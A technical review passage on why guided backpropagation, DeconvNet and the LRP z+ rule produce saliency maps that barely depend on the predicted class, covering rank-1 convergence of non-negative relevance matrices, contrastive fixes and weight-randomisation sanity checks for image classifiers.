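Nie and colleagues use a statistical bound in which the number of filters needed grows in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of values in the patch and ε is the permitted error in the average filter. A 3×3 patch with three colour channels has 27 values, so on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error of 0.1.

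If c = 1, the average filter has a length of only 0.4, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of that length. The random upper weights add further noise. Based on the spread of the terms in gⱼ, the noise in a single patch is about π√(p/N) times the signal, or roughly half the signal for p = 27 values and N = 1,000 filters. Overlap between patches reduces the relative noise, because each pixel's score combines several noisy copies.

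Nie and colleagues tested the role of patch size by comparing a random convolutional network with a random fully connected one, in which every hidden unit receives the whole image. Both were given a 224×224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, applied every two pixels, and the fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. Only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture in the convolutional network, and all three methods produced noise in the fully connected one.

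The estimate above agrees with this result. A 7×7 colour patch has 147 values, so the noise in one patch is 2.4 times the signal, but each pixel lies in about 12 patches, which reduces the ratio to 0.7. In the fully connected network, each hidden unit has 150,528 inputs and there is no overlap, so the noise is about 19 times the signal.

Nie and colleagues then shrank the image to 64×64 pixels and gave the fully connected network 70,000 hidden units. Its guided map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The estimate gives nearly the same noise ratio for both, 1.3 and 1.4, so it doesn't fully explain the difference.

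### Max-pooling and depth

DeconvNet produces noise in the simple network but recognisable pictures in many real ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to max pooling, because DeconvNet sends the signal back only to the positions of the maxima recorded in the forward pass. Rectifier outputs are never negative, so each maximum belongs to an active unit unless every unit in the pooling window is off. If the four units in a 2×2 window were on or off independently with equal probability, all four would be off one time in 16. Using the recorded maxima therefore blocks the signal at most inactive units, as a forward mask would.

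The substitute is imperfect because DeconvNet passes a signal through pooling windows with no active unit and skips active units that were not the maximum. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures. When they added max-pooling to the random convolutional network, DeconvNet's noise became a recognisable picture, while the gradient and guided maps did not change in character. DeconvNet's reliance on max-pooling also explains why it failed in Springenberg and colleagues' network without pooling.

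For deeper random networks, the proof requires the signals that reach the lowest rectifiers to be independent of one another and centred on zero, like the random upper weights. Nie and colleagues derive this by ignoring the effect of any single weight on whether the unit above it is on. This effect, which also makes the average filter point along the patch, is tiny for one weight, but it always has the same direction and adds up over many units.

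Zheng and colleagues object that the backward signals in a deep network are not independent of the activations. Under the guided rule, the signals at a hidden layer come to resemble that layer's activations. They prove that this resemblance helps recover the input image if all the weight vectors in a layer have the same length and are at right angles to one another, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries. So the conclusion for deep random networks still holds, although the original argument for it has a gap.

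Nie and colleagues experimented on VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Applying the guided rule to more layers, from the top down, made the map more similar to the image. Any weight distribution without a preferred direction gave results similar to Gaussian weights, but drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours the diagonals, gave worse results. They found that guided maps of a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced fine detail across the whole image.

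### From random to trained weights

Trained filters have preferred directions. The filters in the first layer of an image classifier mostly detect edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and leaves little in the map. Higher layers discard more patches. The guided map of a trained network is therefore a partial copy of the image that keeps the outlines of objects but loses much of the background.

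This explains how the map looks, but not why it hardly changes with the class. To explain that, Nie and colleagues examined the first dense layer of VGG-16. They picked two of its units at random and found that the histograms of the units' incoming weights were nearly identical, narrow bell curves. From this they inferred that a guided backward pass from any unit in the layer would produce about the same picture. The backward mask lets only positive signals through the layer, so the map for any class combines these pictures with positive weights, and after rescaling the maps for all classes are nearly the same.

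The histograms are weak evidence for this. Suppose one unit has incoming weights of 1 and −1, and another has −1 and 1. Their histograms are the same, but the units respond to opposite patterns and their gradients have opposite signs. Similar histograms imply similar guided maps only if the weights are arranged roughly at random, so that the averaging argument applies.

That assumption has some independent support. In *Why are deep nets reversible*, Arora, Liang and Ma (2015) modelled the reverse of a layer using the same weights transposed, as a backward pass does. They proved that the model works if the weights behave like random numbers, and their tests supported this condition in trained networks such as AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. But trained weights aren't fully random. Zheng and colleagues found that weight vectors in the trained VGG-16 were more similar to each other and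 varied more in length than those in a random one, and that the trained network's guided maps resembled the input less.

### Maps for different classes

The claim that the class hardly matters in trained networks therefore rests mainly on experiments. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. In both the random and the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation.

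They conclude that the gradient is sensitive to the class. But its maps for different classes also differed greatly in the random network, which can't recognise any class, so a large distance between maps doesn't mean that each one highlights the right pixels for its class. A small distance is more informative. If two classes have different logits but nearly the same map, the map can't explain why the network preferred one to the other.

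Sixt and colleagues found the same with a different measure. On 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Guided backpropagation was among the methods scoring very close to 1, while the methods that responded to the class scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the usual test images contain a single object. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, also describes guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as not class discriminative.

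Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported this insensitivity in 2016. They ran AlexNet forward once and recorded which rectifiers were active and where the pooling maxima were. Then they ran separate backward passes from the most active unit of a layer, a randomly chosen unit, and a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting maps barely differed, especially for deep layers. The two researchers concluded that the maps depend mainly on the record from the forward pass and only slightly on the chosen unit.

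They compare this record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which preserves an image's edges even after randomising the strength of every frequency. To measure how much the record contains, they trained networks to reconstruct the image from the classifier's output plus parts of the record. With both the rectifier masks and the pooling maxima, the reconstruction error was 46% lower than with the masks alone and 15% lower than with the maxima alone.

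Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same insensitivity in the plain gradient, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues. The two groups may have reached different results because they compared the maps differently. Two noisy maps can cover the same object and look alike to a viewer even though the pixel-by-pixel distance between them is large.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, without visibly changing it, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map and DeconvNet's map stayed almost the same. This is expected if a method redraws the image, since the altered photograph still looks like a panda. The guided map therefore did not show what had caused the error. They show only one such pair, so the example illustrates the theory but does not measure how often this happens.

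### What training leaves in the map

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, but their own experiments with partly trained networks suggest that this conclusion is too strong. They loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading the rest made almost no difference.

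They also loaded all the trained weights except those of one layer:

| Layer with random weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| First layer of the third convolutional group | Clean, but with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth convolutional group | Clean, without the background |

The map thus depends on the trained convolutional filters, particularly the early ones, as does the network's decision. The map largely omits how the dense layers use the features these filters detect to tell one class from another. It contains more than edges, though. A simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, marked changes in brightness everywhere, whereas the guided map left out some of the background.

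Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how well the maps locate objects by feeding the maps to a standard segmentation program and comparing the results with hand-drawn outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images. The overlap for guided backpropagation was 55.6% with AlexNet and 56.3% with VGG-16, compared with 46.3% when a fixed blob replaced the map. The plain gradient scored 57.1% and 56.3%, so the sharper guided maps were no better at locating objects. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes the networks had learned. The maps therefore pick out foreground objects in general, which can be useful for finding an object but doesn't explain the class the network gave it.

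How much of the image a guided map preserves may also depend on the network. Nie and colleagues got similar results with ResNet-50, apart from grid-like textures that they tentatively attribute to its residual connections. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested how well one can recover small patches of each convolutional layer's input from the layer's representation of them. The difference in recovery between trained and random weights varied from model to model. The paper did not test guided maps, and above the first layer the patches are not parts of the image, but its results are a reason not to assume that training affects every network as it does VGG-16.

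## Why some LRP rules also ignore the upper layers

In deep networks, the z+ rule shares guided backpropagation's fault of producing a map that hardly depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues used the rule to explain a trained VGG-16's outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between the maps added up to 0.000371.

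Gu, Yang and Tresp had already seen this in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, 2018). For each image, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. Gu, Yang and Tresp attributed this to which rectifiers were on and which positions held the pooling maxima in the forward pass, because only those units can receive relevance. But LRP-0 sends relevance through the same units, and in Sixt and colleagues' measurements its maps do change with the class. They reject the earlier explanation and attribute the problem to the absence of negative shares.

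### A long product of non-negative matrices

For a given image, the z+ rule passes relevance through a layer by multiplying it by a matrix Z. Each column of Z lists the shares that one unit gives to the units below. No share is negative, and each column adds up to 1. If r is the relevance at the top of a stack of n layers, the relevance at the bottom is

Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ r

The matrices depend on the image but not on the class, which affects only the starting vector r.

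A network with three units in every layer can illustrate what a long product does. In every layer, the first unit passes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its relevance to the three units below it. The second passes 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the third passes 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The relevance for class A starts entirely on the first unit, for class B on the second, and for class C on the third.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Class C |
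|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | 0.100, 0.300, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.460, 0.330, 0.210 | 0.330, 0.340, 0.330 | 0.210, 0.330, 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.396, 0.333, 0.271 | 0.333, 0.334, 0.333 | 0.271, 0.333, 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.349, 0.333, 0.318 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.318, 0.333, 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.334 |

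The relevance maps for the three classes start with no overlap, but after ten layers they differ by less than 0.001. Each map still sums to 1, so relevance is conserved exactly even though the information about the class disappears.

The product approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. Multiplying any r by such a matrix gives a multiple of that vector, so the upper layers can change only the size and sign of the map. Sixt and Landgraf point out that even the difference in size disappears when software rescales the map for display.

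Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that point into the region where no coordinate is negative, and together they span a cone. Each column of the product Z₁Z₂ is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. These new columns span a narrower cone, and each further matrix narrows it again until only one direction is left.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices under three conditions: the matrices stay bounded in size, they converge to a limit, and that limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they are never both nonzero in the same position, which means that the two units share no inputs. For example, if every unit passed all its relevance to a different unit below, the classes would never mix. The proof tracks the widest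 angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix can never widen that angle, and the conditions ensure that it shrinks to zero.

Dense layers meet the conditions. Whether convolutional layers do depends on their filters. Filters that cover a single position never mix relevance from different parts of the image, so the columns converge only within each position. Overlapping filters mix positions, but more slowly than dense layers.

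Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16, because a theorem about infinite products doesn't establish how similar the columns become after only 16 layers. They treated the convolutions as single-position filters and set negative weights, about half the entries, to zero. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error.

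The speed comes from averaging, since each new column is a weighted sum of hundreds of old ones. What the old columns have in common adds up, and their differences largely cancel. With random weights of this kind and 256 units per layer, each layer shrinks the differences elevenfold by a rough calculation.

### How negative shares prevent convergence

Under LRP-0, some shares are negative, and a sum with negative weights can fall outside the cone. In the example, the columns for the first and third units are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). If a unit in the layer above gives them shares of 2 and −1, the result is (1.1, 0.3, −0.4). If another unit gives them shares of −1 and 2, the result is (−0.4, 0.3, 1.1). These results are further apart than the original columns, so another layer can increase the difference between classes as well as reduce it.

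DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative contributions in separate accounts, but it lets them mix at each linear layer. Negative signals that pass through negative weights join the positive account, and the reverse also happens. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing matters by building a version without it. The two accounts then became separate chains of matrices, and both converged. (The negative chain converges too, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries.)

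The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation. Its backward pass keeps the negative weights, and its backward mask depends on the incoming signal, so no fixed matrix describes the pass. Its maps don't depend on the class because, as Nie and colleagues explained, the two masks together produce an average that resembles the image.

### How far trained networks converge

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on 200 validation images in three trained networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of tiny photographs. They left the weights unchanged, replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, and ran the rest of the backward pass as usual. They did this with two different random vectors and took the cosine of the angle between the two results, which shows how much the result depends on the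 starting vector. If the cosine is 1, the starting vector affects only the size of the result.

The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal that the unit detects, converged more slowly. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge, and their argument that it does rests partly on measurements of a single set of patterns.

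The αβ rule is a useful test of the theory because it has negative shares, which remove the guarantee of convergence. Convergence can still happen if the positive shares dominate, and it did with the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. In simulations, chains of random matrices still converged when the weight on the negative part was below about 4. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested α = 5 and β = 4. With that setting, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

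In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position. A value near 1 means that the relevance at that position has the same pattern across the channels, whatever the starting vector. One starting vector could still put more relevance on the left of the image and another more on the right.

Their structural similarity scores cover the whole map, and by this measure too, only the converging methods gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports a related result for VGG-16 with randomised weights, listing guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution among the methods whose maps ignored the higher layers.

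Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the upper layers may not matter in every application. For signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, local low-level features may be enough, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain little evidence for a competing diagnosis. Even then, the resulting map shows only where those features are and doesn't show how the network weighted them.

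### Using different rules in different layers

The simplest fix is to avoid the z+ rule near the output, where the network separates the classes. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) tested the combination many LRP users had already adopted. It uses LRP-0 or the ε rule in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, often with the flat rule at the input.

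For a photograph of a dog and a cat, combined LRP rules highlighted different animals for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat". The z+ rule, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution marked much the same areas for both classes. LRP-0 applied to the whole network also did, although Sixt and colleagues measured clear differences between LRP-0 maps for different classes. These maps are noisy, like those from the plain gradient, so they may look alike without matching pixel by pixel.

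Kohlbrenner and colleagues then measured how much of each map's positive relevance fell inside the box around the object. This test is fair only if the network relies on the object, so they first checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with a uniform colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering its surroundings, especially for small objects.

The weighted score below divides the share of relevance inside the box by the share of the image that the box covers, so a uniform map scores 1. Pascal VOC photographs often contain several kinds of object, while each ImageNet photograph has a single label.

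| Method | Weighted score, Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | Weighted score, ImageNet (VGG-16) | Share inside the box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| z+ rule throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The combined rules score highest in every column, but the size of their lead depends on the images. On Pascal VOC, where a map has to highlight the right object, they score nearly twice as high as the z+ rule. On ImageNet, the unweighted share inside the box is almost the same for the combined rules and guided backpropagation, because a method that highlights any foreground object will usually highlight the labelled one. For ImageNet objects that cover less than a quarter of the picture, the combined rules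 score 0.397 and guided backpropagation scores 0.312.

Sixt and colleagues found that this repair leaves part of the problem unsolved. In VGG-16, the relevance vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers but began to converge as soon as the αβ rule applied. The dense layers could still make a whole region of the map brighter or darker, but they could not change which details stood out within it. If the network used a cat's ears for one class and its stripes for another, the maps could show that the cat mattered for both classes, but not that different parts of it mattered for each.

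ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, so the repair applies to fewer layers. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid, and after just three 3×3 filters, a central unit depends on the whole grid. Sixt and colleagues found that the relevance still converged across the entire image in this network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also lists one combined preset from a widely used software library among the methods that did not respond to the higher layers of VGG-16, so the result depends on the choice of combination and of measure.

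### Subtracting one map from another

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at the z+ rule differently, through a random walk that starts at an output unit and moves down one layer at a time. The chance of moving to a unit is proportional to its activation times the positive weight that connects it, and the walk never follows negative connections. A unit's relevance is the probability that the walk passes through it. The walk is a Markov chain, since each step depends only on the present position. The influence of the starting unit tends to fade with each step, which is another way to describe convergence to rank 1. Contrastive methods keep the z+ rule and try to recover the small differences between classes.

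Zhang and colleagues noticed that in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also showed the zebra. To correct this, they added an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, whose weights are those of the elephant unit with their signs reversed. If P₁ is the matrix of step probabilities at the top layer and P̄₁ the same matrix for the imaginary units, the contrastive map is

P₀ (P₁ − P̄₁) P₂ P₃ …

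where P₀ selects the class and the probabilities run from left to right down the network. What the two walks have in common cancels, and a final step sets negative values to zero. Only the top layer changes, so one backward pass below it is enough.

They tested the maps with a pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on the named object. On the difficult Pascal VOC images, which contained a small target and at least one other kind of object, contrast raised accuracy from 55.1% to 66.8% with VGG-16 and from 60.4% to 72.3% with GoogLeNet. Without contrast, the method did slightly worse than the plain gradient, which scored 56.8% and 61.4%.

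Zhang and colleagues computed these maps at an intermediate layer rather than at the pixels. In VGG-16, they stopped at the fourth pooling layer, above ten of the 13 convolutional layers, and enlarged the result. The relevance therefore passed through far fewer matrices than in a pixel map, so there was less opportunity for convergence.

Contrast raised the error from 38.7% to 57.0% in a task that required a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph, because the contrastive map usually marked only the object's most distinctive part. Such a map may still be suitable for explaining a choice between classes.

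Contrastive maps can also converge. In the three-unit example, the A-minus-B map starts as (1, −1, 0) and the A-minus-C map as (1, 0, −1). After three layers, they are (0.063, −0.001, −0.062) and (0.125, 0, −0.125). Once rescaled, the two look the same, so the map no longer shows whether A was contrasted with B or with C. Subtraction removes the direction that all maps share, but the next strongest direction then dominates. Sixt and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that the maps would again become insensitive to the class if several dense layers followed the one that Zhang and colleagues changed.

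Gu and colleagues apply the subtraction to complete pixel maps:

contrastive map = max(0, R − R′)

R is the z+ map for the class, with the bounded-pixel rule at the input. R′ starts with the same amount of relevance but distributes it either over all the other classes or through the class's own last-layer weights with reversed signs. Relevance is conserved, so the two maps have the same total and can be subtracted without rescaling. In pictures with zebras and elephants, the contrastive map for each animal showed only that animal.

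Their numerical results are less clear. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they covered a 9×9 patch around the highest point of each map with average colours and measured how far the class score fell.

| Method | Fall in AlexNet | Fall in VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| z+ map | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive map, against other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
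| Contrastive map, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrast improved on the z+ map in both networks, but guided backpropagation found the most damaging patch in VGG-16, even though its map barely changes with the class. A method can do well on this test by finding a spot that matters for many classes at once, because most of these photographs show one main object and the test uses only a single point of each map.

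A third repair, from Gupta and Arora's *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), computes a map for every class and keeps a pixel's score only if the chosen class gives it the highest positive or the lowest negative score. They developed the method for gradient × input and also applied it to LRP. To compare scores between classes, they rely on completeness, which means that each class's map adds up to its logit.

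That property would make the method fail if the maps had fully converged, because each map would then be the same picture multiplied by its class's logit. With positive logits, the predicted class has the largest multiplier, so it would win every pixel and keep its map unchanged, while every other class would get a blank map. Competition and subtraction both depend on the backward pass preserving differences between the classes' maps.

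### What the two families have in common

Convergence explains why z+ maps ignore the class, but it does not explain why the one remaining direction looks like the photograph. Nie and colleagues explain the resemblance, but only for guided backpropagation in networks with random weights. Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both families of methods, in which deleting negative terms turns the backward signal towards the activations, and this alignment carries through each layer down to the input.

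They support this with two theorems. The first is that deleting negative terms raises the sum of activation times signal, as already derived for guided backpropagation. The second is that the angle between signals and activations can only shrink, because deleting negative signals also shortens the signal vector.

The other is the earlier result for weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. With such weights, passing down a signal aligned with the layer's activations produces a signal aligned with the layer's input.

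The small network with hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) meets these conditions exactly, since its weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the activations are 5 and 1. For the output h₁ − h₂, the true signals at the hidden units are 1 and −1, and guided backpropagation keeps only the first.

| | Signal at the hidden units | Cosine with the activations (5, 1) | Signal at the input | Cosine with the input (3, 2) |
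|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 0.55 | 0, 2 | 0.55 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 0.98 | 1, 1 | 0.98 |

Deleting one signal raises the cosine from 0.55 to 0.98, and the weights fully preserve this alignment back to the input. The z+ rule gives the same direction. Dividing its relevances of 2.4 and 1.6 by the inputs gives a signal of 0.8 for each. The z+ map also includes the multiplication by the input, so here it is an exact copy of the image at 0.8 times its brightness.

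The effect is weaker when the weight vectors differ in length. Suppose the second unit's weights are three times as large and the output is h₁ + h₂. The activations are then (5, 3), and their cosine with the signal at the hidden layer, (1, 1), is 0.97. The signal at the input is (4, −2), and its cosine with the image is only 0.50 because the longer weight vector contributes too much to it. Trained weight vectors differ in length and overlap in direction, so the second theorem describes them only approximately.

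### Testing alignment against the earlier theories

An explanation of behaviour that is already known needs new predictions to distinguish it from other explanations. Zheng and colleagues use three comparisons for this purpose and present them as support for alignment over the earlier theories.

One test compares signals sent back from the most active units with signals sent back from the least active ones. If a chain of matrices has converged, the starting unit can't matter. If alignment is the explanation, it should matter, because strongly active units are those whose weights resemble the input. In the small network, starting from the unit with activation 5 gives an input signal of (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the input, while starting from the unit with activation 1 gives (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.20.

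Another test removes weights instead of randomising them. In the weight randomisation test, an unchanged map counts as a sign that the weights have no influence on it. Alignment suggests a different reading, as the earlier example with eight filter directions illustrates. The four directions nearest the patch add up to (2.61, 0), and a fresh set of evenly spread random filters would give nearly the same sum. But removing the two active directions on one side of the patch leaves (1.31, −1.31), which points 45 degrees away from the patch. The map depends little on the particular weights as long as they cover all directions, which they still do after randomisation but may not after removal.

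The remaining comparison is between random weights drawn from a ring and ones drawn uniformly. The rank-1 theorem gives no obvious reason for the two to behave differently, since it requires only overlapping non-negative shares. But the distribution determines the lengths and directions of the weight vectors, and alignment depends on both.

These comparisons concern the mechanism that produces the maps, and evidence of alignment does not show that the maps are faithful. If anything, it weakens the case for their faithfulness, because a signal that aligns with the input will look like the input regardless of how the network uses that input.

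### Maps as "information used"

Zheng and colleagues suggest reading such a map as a picture of the information the network used, not as a score for how much each pixel mattered. This more modest interpretation fits Nie and colleagues' results with partly trained networks, whose guided maps showed less background when more of the convolutional layers were trained.

But "used" is too strong if it means that the output depended on the information. Both methods can credit an input whose effects cancel out, as those of x₂ do in max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂). One could still say that the network processed the information.

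The opposite error is harder to reconcile with the interpretation. Both methods give zero to the two inputs in Shrikumar and colleagues' example, although the network uses them. So a blank area in the map doesn't show that the network ignored that part of the image.

The maps also mostly highlight contours, but Sixt and colleagues cite experiments in which image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. For example, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin misled the classifiers. If texture decided the answer, a map with a sharp outline draws attention to the wrong information.

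Under this reading, the map also doesn't show which output used the information. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, they can at most show what reached the upper layers, where the network distinguishes the two classes. Such a map may give a useful hint about whether a classifier has discarded the background, but explaining why it answered "cat" requires a method that keeps the negative evidence from those layers.

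## What changes when the weights are randomised

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that it often doesn't. Networks with random weights gave explanations that looked like those of trained networks and scored as similar on numerical measures. The team suspected that low-level features dominate the explanations, and that a network's architecture shapes those features even before training. In a longer paper later that year, they found that the gradient map passed this test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

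### The tests of 2018

The longer paper uses three procedures:

- Cascading randomisation replaces the weights of the top layer, then also those of the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remain.
- Single-layer randomisation replaces one layer and leaves the others trained.
- The random-label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the original.

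The main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which the team randomised in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The random-label test used only these small networks, which fitted more than 95% of the shuffled training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

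Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using rank correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet, they also compared structural similarity and edge directions. Gradient maps compared with pure noise scored close to zero on all of these measures.

Guided maps barely changed as the upper layers became random, and they failed the random-label test too. In one example, the team computed two guided maps of an X-ray for a network that estimates bone age, one with its trained weights and one with entirely random weights, and the maps were virtually indistinguishable.

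The team compared such methods to edge detectors, which need neither a model nor training data. They also explained why a convolutional network can produce edges without training. In a network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a rectifier at every position and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units covering it are on. The same units are on throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge the pattern changes, so even the unmodified gradient traces edges.

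### The bug in the guided maps

Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading randomisation test, and their maps for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM differed from those published in 2018. They confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the original maps from changing when the randomisation reached the early layers.

The finding about the upper layers still holds in the corrected test on VGG-16. The guided map stayed the same when the last layer was randomised, and structural similarity remained close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised too.

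The claim that guided maps ignore the early layers doesn't hold. Nie and colleagues' experiments also contradict it, since randomising only the first convolutional layer made the guided map blurry. The bone-age example compares a trained network with one whose early layers were also random. It is weaker evidence than it looks because Sixt and colleagues don't say whether the bug affected it.

Sixt and colleagues also tested the z+ rule, which failed along with guided backpropagation. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z+ map, because the rule gives every unit the sign of the output. They therefore compared each map with both the original map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

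Sarpong and Commey's table of published results lists guided backpropagation as failing both the weight test and the random-label test, and LRP with the ε rule as passing the weight test. The table has no entry for the z+ rule, so it doesn't show that LRP passes in general.

### Signs, black pixels and the multiplication by the input

Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped invent integrated gradients, objected to how the 2018 workshop paper compared maps. Their response, *A Note about* (2018), shows that taking absolute values can hide a change in the sign of every score. Suppose the inputs are 9 and 1, and the gradients are 1 and −1 in the trained network but −1 and 1 in the random one. Gradient × input gives 9 and −1 for the trained network and −9 and 1 for the random one, but the absolute values are 9 and 1 for both.

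A further problem is that black pixels raise the rank correlation between maps. Nearly 80% of an MNIST picture is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the weights. If the same half of the entries is zero in two maps and the rest are random positive values, the maps have a rank correlation of more than 0.8.

On 50 MNIST digits, with the black pixels left out, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. The remaining correlation came from the multiplication by the input, since multiplying the same image by two different random vectors gives products whose absolute values correlate at 0.424 on average. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero.

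Sundararajan and Taly tested only integrated gradients, but the point also applies to LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in rectifier networks. It doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the input.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without this multiplication. In an Inception network, structural similarity after randomisation was almost twice as high with the multiplication. In a BERT model they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the maps became dissimilar either way. They attribute this to how each token is scored. The model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and the positive and negative scores for those numbers tend to cancel when added together.

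Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results for images don't carry over to text. However, they used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text, which may explain part of the difference. The rank correlations they also computed had medians near zero for both images and text.

### When the task decides the result

A trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because both maps are correct. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit. A random network that responds to any bright stroke would produce much the same map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) describes the task as a confounder, since it determines both the trained weights and the images used in the test.

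They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network:

- In a half-digit task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete.
- In a task with two objects, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
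- In a task with pairs of photographs, they placed an image from one group of five classes, such as espresso, beside one from another group, such as baboon. A ResNet-18 learned to name only the object from the first group and reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation check in all three tasks. Its maps for trained networks differed from its maps for random ones and, in the tasks with two objects, highlighted the object that determined the answer. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method. They worry that the check is too weak to distinguish between methods.

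Their evidence consists of example maps, and it concerns training as a whole. A network trained only to identify the espresso can learn to suppress the baboon in its convolutional layers, and guided maps do reflect those layers. Separate networks were also trained for the digit and the added shape. A harder test would use one network with outputs for both objects and check whether the guided map moves from one object to the other when the chosen output changes. The results therefore contradict the claim that guided maps are independent of the model, but not the claim that they are insensitive to the class.

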